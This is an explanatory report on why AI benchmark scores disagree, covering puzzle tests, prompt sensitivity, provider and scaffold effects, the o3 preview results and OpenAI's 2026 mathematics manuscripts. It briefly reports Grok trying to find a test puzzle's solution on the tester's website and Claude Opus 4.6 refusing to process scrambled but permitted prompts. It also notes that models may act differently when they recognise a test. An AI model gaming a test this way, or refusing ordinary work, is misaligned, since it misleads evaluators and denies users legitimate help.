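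Claude Opus 4.5 gave a wrong grid after 23 seconds. Joshua8 AI also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, took 15 seconds to write a working Sudoku solver that ran in under a tenth of a second. This comparison comes close to directly measuring how much the ban on code hurts performance.

*Mainstream AI Agents in a Logic Number Puzzle Contest* (Min, 2026) tested ten free consumer chatbots on Calcudoku puzzles and allowed them to use code. In a Calcudoku, every row and column contains each digit once, and groups of cells must produce a given result, such as two digits that add up to 5. Patrick Min, who runs a Calcudoku site, gave the chatbots up to seven puzzles, from an easy 4×4 to a difficult 9×9, and eliminated each one at its first failure. If a chatbot had several modes, each mode competed separately.

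Gemini's "Thinking" mode solved six puzzles and Grok's "Expert" mode solved five. None of the 20 entries solved the seventh, which Min's C++ program finished in 0.13 seconds. Five entries failed the 4×4 puzzle.

Elimination saves the tester time but makes the ranking unreliable, because one bad attempt could put a good model near the bottom. A chatbot that solves 80% of such puzzles would be eliminated in the first two rounds 36% of the time.

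ChatGPT solved one puzzle and Microsoft's Copilot solved four, although Min lists GPT-5.2 as the model behind both. Some of the difference may be luck, but the products also differ in their instructions, tools and thinking time. Web access is another risk, since Grok tried to find the sixth puzzle on Min's site, where it could have downloaded the solution.

### Why the tests disagree

The table lists the chat models first and the specialised solvers last. "Not stated" means the published description of the test omits the detail.

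| Test | Puzzles | Attempts | Code allowed | Reasoning effort or time | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giannoulis and colleagues, two general models | Random 9×9, 24 clues in the example | 1,000 per model and format | No | Answer only | 0% |
| Giannoulis and colleagues, three reasoning models | Random 9×9, 24 clues in the example | 10 per model and format | No | Not stated | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, three reasoning models | Sudoku-Extreme | Not stated | Not stated | High for o3-mini, "8K" for Claude | 0.0% |
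| Logical Intelligence, chat models | "Hard" 9×9 | Not stated | No | Effort not stated, up to 90 seconds | 2% |
| Joshua8 AI, 79 models | One easy 9×9, 38 clues | 1 per model | No | Mixed, up to 5 minutes | 7 of 79 |
| Min, chatbots | Calcudoku, 4×4 to 9×9 | Up to 7 per entry | Yes | Each product's own modes | 6 of 7 at best |
| Shah and colleagues, trained network | 9×9 that needs no guessing | 100,000 | No | Five drafts | 94.2% |
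| Giannoulis and colleagues, trained network | Random 9×9 | 100,000 | No | Writes out its guesses | 98.9% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Sudoku-Extreme | About 423,000 | No | Up to 16 rounds of revision | 87.4% |
| Kona | "Hard" 9×9 | About 13,500 | No | 0.3 seconds on average | 96.2% |

Training on Sudoku explains the largest gap in scores. The specialised solvers all score above 85%, whether they write tokens or revise a whole grid, while no chat model without code scores above 7% on random or hard puzzles.

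Some chat models solved the newspaper puzzle while others failed every puzzle in the appendix, probably because of a difference in difficulty. A solver given 38 clues has 43 cells to fill, mostly by simple deductions, while one given 24 clues has 57 and may have to guess. The models in the newspaper test were also newer and were not told to avoid backtracking, which may have helped.

Running code is the most likely reason for the good results on Calcudoku, but Min's test can't isolate its effect. The modes that ran code also tended to think for longer, and two entries that were supposed to be able to run code, LeChat Think and Qwen3-Coder, solved only the 4×4 puzzle.

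The number of attempts explains none of the large gaps, but it affects how much weight each result deserves. GPT-4o's zero in 1,000 attempts is strong evidence about that model with that prompt. With only 10 attempts, o3-mini's zero is weak evidence even about o3-mini, and very little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are several releases newer than any chat model in the table.

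## How far scores move with wording, settings and provider

The Sudoku tests disagreed partly because they used different puzzles and time limits. But testers who give the same questions to the same model can also get different scores, in part because they word the prompt differently.

In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this variation for each question. They ask a question in several wordings that mean the same thing, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city is France's capital?", and call the share that the model answers correctly the question's accessibility. A model that gets seven of ten wordings right has an accessibility of 0.7 on that question. The spread of these shares across a benchmark is the model's accessibility profile.

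### Two models that both score 60%

Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly under every wording and the other 40% under no wording, while model B answers every question correctly under 60% of wordings. An ordinary benchmark, with one wording per question, would score both at about 60%.

| Chance of success on a random question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One wording | 60% | 60% |
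| At least one of five wordings | 60% | 99% |
| All five wordings | 60% | 8% |

Formally, the accessibility of question q is

A_q = Pr[Y(M, c, f) = 1],

where M is the model, f is a wording drawn at random from the reasonable ways to ask q, and c is everything the tester keeps fixed, such as the instructions, tools and scoring. Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Access@k (at least one success in k wordings) and Reliable@k (success in all k) work like pass@k and pass^k, with A_q as the chance of success and new wordings in place of repeated tries. Both are averaged over all questions.

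Model B is better for Sudoku or programming, where software can check each answer and ask again if it is wrong. Model B would need about 1.7 tries per question on average. Model A is better when many people ask the same question in different words and all need the right answer. Its owner can also find out which questions it gets right and send the rest to a person. This wouldn't work with model B, because it isn't reliable on any question.

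Faghih and colleagues also recommend Reliable@k when errors may go unnoticed or when one answer feeds automatically into the next step. That advice holds only if the steps repeat the same question. In a chain of five different random questions, both models answer all five correctly about 8% of the time. If nobody can check the answers, model B can still improve by taking the majority answer over five wordings, which would raise its score to at least 68% if its errors are independent. Model A would stay at 60%.

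### What the profiles showed

The main comparison tested 18 to 21 models per benchmark with reasoning switched off. They ranged from small open models to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-Mini, and did not include the flagships of late 2026. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the alternative wordings. Two other OpenAI models and a program that tests whether one sentence implies another then had to accept each wording. Every question had at least five valid wordings, and the median was seven to ten, depending on the benchmark.

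None of the six benchmarks consists of puzzles. The figures below are medians over the models:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on the original wording | Right under every wording | Right under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
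| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL (calls to software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |

The last column can overstate a model's knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random on each of seven tries would have an 87% chance of being right at least once.

The middle column may be too low, because some wordings may not mean quite the same as the original. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2.3% of the GSM8K pairs they examined. If all of those were faulty, about 13% of the GSM8K questions would have at least one faulty wording. For the median model, the wording affected the result on about 20% of questions. Comparisons between models are safer, since every model got the same wordings.

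Random variation explains only part of the effect of wording. Four models answered some of the questions again with more random sampling, five times per wording. On TruthfulQA, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, while answers to two different wordings differed 17.2% of the time. Answers differed more across wordings than within the same wording in 11 of 12 such comparisons.

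Faghih and colleagues stress how often models with similar averages differ in reliability. Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most two points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of pairs. This is less surprising than it sounds, because Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average. If two models have exactly the same average, a model that leads on Access@2 must trail by the same amount on Reliable@2.

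Only 11 pairs had both gaps above two points, but a few gaps were large. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-Mini led the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B by 9.6 points when all five wordings had to succeed, but trailed it by 6.8 points when one success was enough. Accuracy can also mislead someone who needs consistent answers. In 24% of the 164 pairs with accuracies within three points of each other, the more accurate model had fewer questions that it got right under every wording.

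Reasoning doesn't always make answers more consistent across wordings. For six Qwen3 models, turning reasoning on raised the average share of GSM8K questions answered correctly under every wording from 70.5% to 78.3%. On MMLU, it lowered that share from 51.6% to 40.6%, although accuracy fell by only three percentage points.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

In the best-known early measurement, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the format of the prompt, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label, and not its words. On one task, this moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, by 76 points. That was an extreme case, and the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the median gap was 6.4 points and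 the largest was 56.

Some of that sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted a model as right if it gave the correct answer the highest probability among the allowed options. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. The accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across 12 prompts. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers by their meaning, the standard deviation of accuracy across the prompts fell from 28 points to half a point.

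But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of answers from six benchmarks, all 12 prompts gave the same result on only 73% of questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the Maryland group behind the accessibility profiles, found the same pattern in 13 models. Rewording usually changed average accuracy by five points or less, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong.

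In that study, all 13 models did worse on reworded GSM8K questions, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, because a model that has memorised a question should do best on the original wording, but so would rewordings that were slightly less clear than the originals.

Recent reasoning models seem much steadier on average. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, compares three recent reasoning models across prompts that differ in wording, level of detail, answer format and where the problem appears. The standard deviations of their scores were between 0.3 and 1.9 points. With ten prompts, that would typically mean a gap of one to six points between the best and worst scores.

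Some recent models can cope with scrambled text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) reversed the words of competition problems, wrote them in zigzags or interleaved them with other problems, and told the models how to decode the result. Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by about half for the worst-affected open models. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process the prompts. From the score alone, a tester could have mistaken those refusals for poor reasoning.

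*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the problem persists. It tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on multiple-choice questions. The most harmful kind of typo or spacing change lowered Claude's score by 6.5 points on average, while the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered it by only 0.4. GPT-5, with its reasoning at the minimum setting, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

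So the average effect of rewording a question without introducing typos has probably shrunk for strong models that are allowed to reason. Typos still affect scores, at least for models that answer with little or no reasoning, and the result on a single question can still depend on its wording.

### Other reasons why testers get different scores

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes what else varies when a research group runs benchmarks itself. Its main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Four common software packages give models different instructions for this test and use different default temperatures, ranging from 0 to 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token.

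OpenAI's open model gpt-oss had average scores from 74% to 80% under different prompts and temperatures. The standard error of a single run on 198 questions is about three points, so chance could easily explain this range.

A larger gap appeared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch suspects the settings differed but can't tell how, because developers often don't publish their prompt and temperature. Such a gap seems unusual, since most developers' reported scores on this test closely matched Epoch's own.

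A model's name may not be enough to repeat a test either. Anthropic released two different models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Epoch's comparison uses the October one. Test setups also change. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly after a major upgrade to Epoch's setup for the benchmark, in which models fix bugs in real software. Epoch reran key models and removed the older results from its default chart.

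The program that extracts a model's answers can distort its score. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing gets 25%, three older open models scored between 13% and 15% because they often failed to write "Answer:" followed by a letter, and Epoch's program gave no points for those responses. A score below chance is easy to notice, but the same fault might lower a stronger model's score from 80% to 70% without anyone suspecting it.

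For open-weight models, the company that runs the model can affect scores more than the prompt does. Epoch found that some providers returned empty or cut-off replies, allowed fewer tokens than advertised, or rejected requests when busy. With gpt-oss, the effort setting never reached Amazon's service correctly, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, ran the official weights on its own machines and compared commercial services with that reference. On a test of tool calls, some services scored 22% with gpt-oss-120b, against 37% for the reference. With GLM-5.2, the services with the tightest output limits scored half the reference score or less on a set of hard science questions. Most services running DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so a bad result from one provider doesn't mean all are unreliable.

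The scaffold also has a large effect when a model works through many steps with tools. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of tasks with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another scaffold. Some models often failed to call Epoch's tools at all, which counted as failing the task.

Even the computer's memory can affect the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource limits. The model scored six points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra memory mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it also let the model succeed with approaches that needed large software packages. Anthropic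 advises doubting leads of less than three points on such tests unless the setups match.

### Best, standard or typical prompts

Evaluators must decide which prompt's score to report. The best prompt anyone can find is the right choice for learning what a model can do, as in Mira's Sudoku question or a test for dangerous abilities. The same applies to scaffolds, and Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code for assessing the frontier of model abilities.

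The drawback is that the result depends on how hard someone searched for a good prompt. Software that searches for better prompts doesn't always find them. In the accessibility study, two such programs raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA from 49.0% to 56.7% but lowered it on GSM8K from 92.2% to 89.6%. The best of many prompts also needs a retest on fresh questions, as in the A::B contest.

A standard prompt is better for comparing models, because it is cheap, anyone can repeat the test, and no company can gain an advantage by spending more on prompts. But the same prompt may suit one model better than another, which led to the worry in 2023 that comparisons of models were really comparisons of prompts. Sclar and colleagues found that when one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points in one prompt format, the other led by at least two points in a different format 14% of the time.

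Using several standard prompts reduces this risk and need not require more queries. Faghih and colleagues asked half the questions in two wordings each and found that this estimated average accessibility about as precisely as accuracy on the same questions. This worked on every benchmark except MATH-500, which had only 106 questions.

Typical wording is the best choice for predicting what users will get. If a customer types a question only once, it helps them little that a researcher's prompt would have worked. But it is hard to find out what people type. The wordings in the accessibility study are fluent rewrites by a language model, and typos hurt performance more than paraphrases do, so the profiles probably overstate how well models handle hurried messages. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even realistic wording doesn't guarantee that a score will carry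 over to ordinary use.

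## Results that outsiders cannot reproduce

When Epoch AI and Anthropic got different scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, other testers could run the model and look for the cause. They can't do that when only the developer has access to a model. In 2023, waiting lists for GPT-4 delayed outside testers for a few months. OpenAI never released the version of o3 that set two records in December 2024, so outsiders cannot reproduce those results.

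One record was on the original ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The other was on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

### The o3 preview on ARC

OpenAI let ARC Prize test the model before the announcement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 puzzles that the foundation keeps off the web and for 400 public ones. "At OpenAI's direction", the foundation tested the model at two levels of compute. The model made six attempts (samples) at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher.

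| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens in total | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unpublished | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 100 unpublished | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The costs are guesses, because OpenAI never set a price for the preview. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run on the public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 per puzzle, and gave no cost for the larger run, as Willison noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*. In March 2025, ARC Prize began basing its estimates on the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called this a closer comparison but "still a proxy", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*.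 In December 2025, ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens.

The $167 in the table implies a price of about $600 per million tokens, so ARC Prize probably forgot to update that row. At $80 per million tokens, the figure would be $22.

The choice of token price also determined whether a run met the $10,000 cost limit on ARC's public leaderboard. At $80 per million tokens, the cheaper run on the unpublished puzzles cost $2,680, and ARC Prize gave it first place. At $600, the same run would have cost $20,100, which is over the limit. The larger run would have cost $34,200 per puzzle at that price, compared with about $5 per puzzle for people.

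OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles. This wasn't cheating, because those puzzles are meant for training and the unpublished ones follow different rules. But practice with the format may have helped, and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training. The foundation still wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", though it conceded that it could only speculate about how o3 worked. ARC Prize also didn't explain how the system got from 1,024 samples to an answer.

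ARC Prize published the prompt, the results and o3's attempts from the high-compute tests, and asked readers to work out why the model had failed about 9% of the public puzzles.

### The o3 that people could buy

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the other differences. The released o3 accepted images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. It couldn't use as much compute as the preview. OpenAI hadn't trained it directly on ARC, although its training data probably included some of the public puzzles.

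On the unpublished puzzles, the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, well below the preview's 75.7% at its cheaper setting. At high effort, it returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score on all 100 would have been about 30% if it had failed every missing puzzle and about 93% if it had solved them all. ARC Prize expected a score nearer the lower end, because the model had tended to return answers to easier puzzles first. It left the high-effort result off its leaderboard.

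OpenAI changed the model, the amount of compute and the training on ARC between the two tests, so the fall from 75.7% to 53% can't show how much the extra compute or the training had contributed to the preview's score. But the second test showed what customers were getting, and anyone could repeat it on the public puzzles with ARC Prize's testing program. Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the 87.5% score, but this matters less now that public models score higher on the same kind of puzzle.

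### FrontierMath and who had the answers

The other record, o3's score on FrontierMath, drew more suspicion because OpenAI had run the test itself and had the answers. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25%, while earlier models had scored about 2%, as *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* recounts. The problems were secret and the model was private, so readers could not check the figure.

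OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive.

Epoch's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission ahead of the o3 announcement. According to *bruce's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, the version of the FrontierMath paper dated December 20, the day of the o3 announcement, thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not explain who owned the problems and who could see the solutions until January 2025, after a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* had started an argument about it.

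Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement either. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them, since the contract never prohibited it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor.

In reply to the January post, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. One commenter advised getting that in writing and offered an even-money bet that OpenAI would refuse. Another objection was that a company can gain an advantage from test problems without training on them. It could use them to check a reward model, a program that scores a model's reasoning during training, or to choose the best of several versions of a model. Either use would tend to raise the final score.

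An OpenAI employee went further than the verbal agreement, stating that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", and had not trained on anything derived from the problems or aimed at them. If true, this answers the objection, but outsiders could not check it.

Epoch had described the planned set of 50 problems as a safeguard for independent verification, but bruce pointed out that the set didn't exist yet. Epoch's project lead, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on those problems.

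Even when finished, this safeguard will have two weaknesses. OpenAI would receive the problem statements, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. If a model scores about 25%, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 points between its score on these 50 problems and its score on the other 250, so comparing the two would probably reveal a serious leak but not a small one.

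In April 2025, Epoch tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have scored higher in December because it used a better scaffold, more compute or different problems. The December test used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch's used 290. OpenAI attributed the difference to optimising the released model for speed and everyday use.

The ARC results make these explanations easier to believe, because the preview also did much better than the released o3 on ARC puzzles, whose answers OpenAI didn't have. A fall from 25% to 10% is therefore roughly what one might expect without any misuse of the FrontierMath solutions. Only a test of the December model on unseen problems could have ruled out misuse.

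### A proof anyone can check

Outsiders need access to the model to check a benchmark score, but they can check a proof from its text alone. This difference is important in OpenAI's largest release of results from a private model.

OpenAI began training that model on August 28, 2026. By September 21 it had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On October 6 the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript.

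None of the three came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. About 45% of the papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. If the check succeeds, nobody has to trust the model, the company or a referee about the steps of the proof.

A reader still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns whole numbers a, b and c:

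for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because it can make a statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

290 of OpenAI's theorems have some Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena suspects that the company published before some of the code was complete, and had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

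Checking can also take more computing power than most readers have. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code were too much for the author's computer. Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The reviewer did not need the model for this check but still depended on the company.

Writing the code is a large job too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised. This is probably part of why more than half of the October papers had no code. Mathematicians have to check those papers by reading them.

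A correct proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. OpenAI told reporters that most of the math results it posted came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). If a mathematician had instead guided the model through ten rounds of corrections, the same proof would be just as valid but weaker evidence that the model can work alone. Readers have only OpenAI's account of how much guidance the model received.

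### Nine percent of what?

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Its success rate was therefore about 9% (372 of 4,000). Outsiders could not have calculated this rate by checking the 722 manuscripts, because it depends on the problems for which OpenAI had nothing to publish.

The rate of complete solutions is below 9%, because the 372 include problems on which the model made progress without a full solution. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* calls the 372 "families" of related results, and one attempt may have produced several papers. The 9% also depends on how the company chose the 4,000. A model that solves 9% of the most famous open problems is much stronger than one that solves 9% of the questions at the end of ordinary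 research papers.

Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated compute time per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. There were nearly 11 attempts for each problem with a result, so if a failed attempt used as much compute as a successful one, each result took about 32 hours in total. That may still be modest for an open problem, but a mathematics department would need to know the total before paying for the model.

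OpenAI had been less forthcoming in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, again with Lean proofs and results from an unreleased model. Willison (2026) reported a cost of under $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

TheHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a claim from unnamed sources that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get those ten solutions. That would be a success rate of 2%, and at $2,000 per attempt, each solution would have cost $100,000. Nobody seems to have confirmed the figure of 500. The ten theorems are proved either way, but readers can't tell whether to expect the model to solve another problem 2% of the time or far more often.

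Another OpenAI experiment, in February 2026, avoided this difficulty. Eleven mathematicians wrote First Proof, a set of ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and gave AI systems a week to solve them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company ran an internal model on all ten, and it includes the attempts. OpenAI first thought six were right, then lowered the count to at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

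Outsiders had chosen the problems and fixed their number, so OpenAI couldn't leave failures out of the count. But with only ten problems, five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Experts also had to judge the proofs, which is slow, and the count changed from six to five because of a mistake in that kind of judgement.

### Five kinds of uneven access

Outsiders can lack the model, the compute to run it as the developer did, the test questions, the exact settings, or a record of the failures. They lacked different things in these cases:

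| What outsiders could get | o3 preview on ARC | o3 preview on FrontierMath | The 722 manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | No, except ARC Prize | No | No |
| Compute used | Tokens published, price uncertain | Not published | Average for successful results |
| Questions | 400 of the 500 | A few samples; OpenAI had the full set | Yes |
| Settings | Prompt and number of samples | Not published | A general description and ten reasoning summaries |
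| Failures | Attempts from the high-compute tests | Not published | The approximate number of problems tried |

Even with access to the model, outsiders would still have faced obstacles to reproducing these results. Repeating the o3 preview run would have required substantial funding, since ARC Prize currently estimates that it cost $456,000. On FrontierMath, a researcher who had the problems but didn't know OpenAI's scaffold might have got a score of 10% without being able to explain it.

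Compute was also one reason OpenAI didn't sell the preview in the form ARC Prize had tested. The company told the foundation that the released o3 didn't have the same level of compute available. OpenAI gave a different reason for caution with its 2026 mathematics model. It considered deploying these abilities responsibly important beyond mathematics because new mathematics may have many applications. In October, it said it was working to release the model responsibly.

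Keeping test questions secret is also reasonable, because it helps prevent contamination. But secrecy protects a benchmark only if the developers whose models it tests can't see the answers either. FrontierMath kept its problems from the public but gave the solutions to a developer that stood to gain from a high score.

Many mathematicians weren't satisfied with these reasons. In September 2026, after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board, nine prominent researchers instead set up the independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). They take no payment from AI companies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 survey replies and asks companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models altogether. According to Alonso's Spanish review, *Reseña de «Responsible release of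 AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), the group also wants fair access to the technology so that science doesn't split into tiers.

Stopping such tests would be the most complete remedy, because every published result would then come from a model that others could run, and mathematicians could measure the success rate themselves. But a company has to test a model before releasing it, if only to learn whether release is safe, and a model that can solve open problems will solve some of them during the tests. OpenAI argued that it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics to build better tools for scientists.

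For companies that carry on, AGMAI recommends disclosures that come close to a complete attempt log. For each result, the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and report how many others of similar difficulty the model had failed to solve. The papers should go into a repository that no AI company controls.

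OpenAI followed part of this advice. It published estimates of compute, statistics on attempted problems and ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but it put the papers in its own GitHub repository while it looked for a community-run alternative. The mathematicians who advised the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

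Outside testers such as ARC Prize are another remedy, though their independence can be limited. ARC Prize held the unpublished puzzles and reported both the model's training on public ones and its failures. But OpenAI decided which model ARC Prize could test and at what levels of compute, and the two announced the results together at an OpenAI event. An outside tester is more independent when it can choose the settings, publish a bad score and retest the same model later.

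The company writes the logs, so it could leave out failures without anyone knowing. Relying on testers avoids this problem. The A::B contest suggests a partial fix for logs. Before a run, the company could publish a hash of the full list of problems and settings, then reveal the list afterwards with every result. This would stop it from dropping failures later, but it could still try the problems in private first and list only the promising ones. Having outsiders choose new problems, as First Proof did, would prevent this.

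## Public wagers on AI milestones and how they were settled

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Outsiders couldn't run either model, but a wager from 2022 and several betting markets depended on whether the scores counted. The markets didn't all treat the scores the same way, because their rules differed in details that had probably seemed minor when they were written.

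### Two forecasts about a gold medal

IMO contestants get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. The score needed for gold changes from year to year.

In November 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a concrete prediction on which they disagreed. Christiano (2022) recorded the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold there in any year up to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

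Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they had given to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit from a gold medal, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, from no gold medal. Christiano advised anyone who had trusted them equally to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if he gained the bit, but later moved this advice to a footnote because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

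A gold medal was also an imperfect test of Christiano's doubts. He expected machines to fail on the unusual, hard problems, but thought a fairly conventional theorem prover might solve enough easy ones to win gold in a lucky year. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest gave the example of 2015, when a specialised program might have scored 35 points without being able to attempt the sixth problem.

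Betting on the hardest problem wasn't clearly better, because the committee chooses problems that are hard for teenagers, and these may not be hard for machines. Christiano had defined the hardest problem in advance as problem 6, with exceptions that depended on the subject. Another commenter pointed out that such a rule could easily have selected problem 3 in 2005, which software with the right tool can prove in one line.

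### The borrowed rule and the disputed years

The forecasters took their conditions from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public proposal for testing AI on the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI would receive each problem in Lean, a proof-checking language, and return a proof that Lean could check within ten minutes. It would have as much time as a human contestant and could not earn partial credit. It had to be open source and released publicly before the contest's first day.

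Yudkowsky noticed the last condition after giving his number. He called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make the answer NO even if the ability existed, and restated his forecast in terms of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". His new wording avoided that obstacle but no longer matched Christiano's, since an AI built in November 2025 would satisfy only Yudkowsky's.

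The description of Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the main betting market on the wager, included both versions. The market would resolve YES if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

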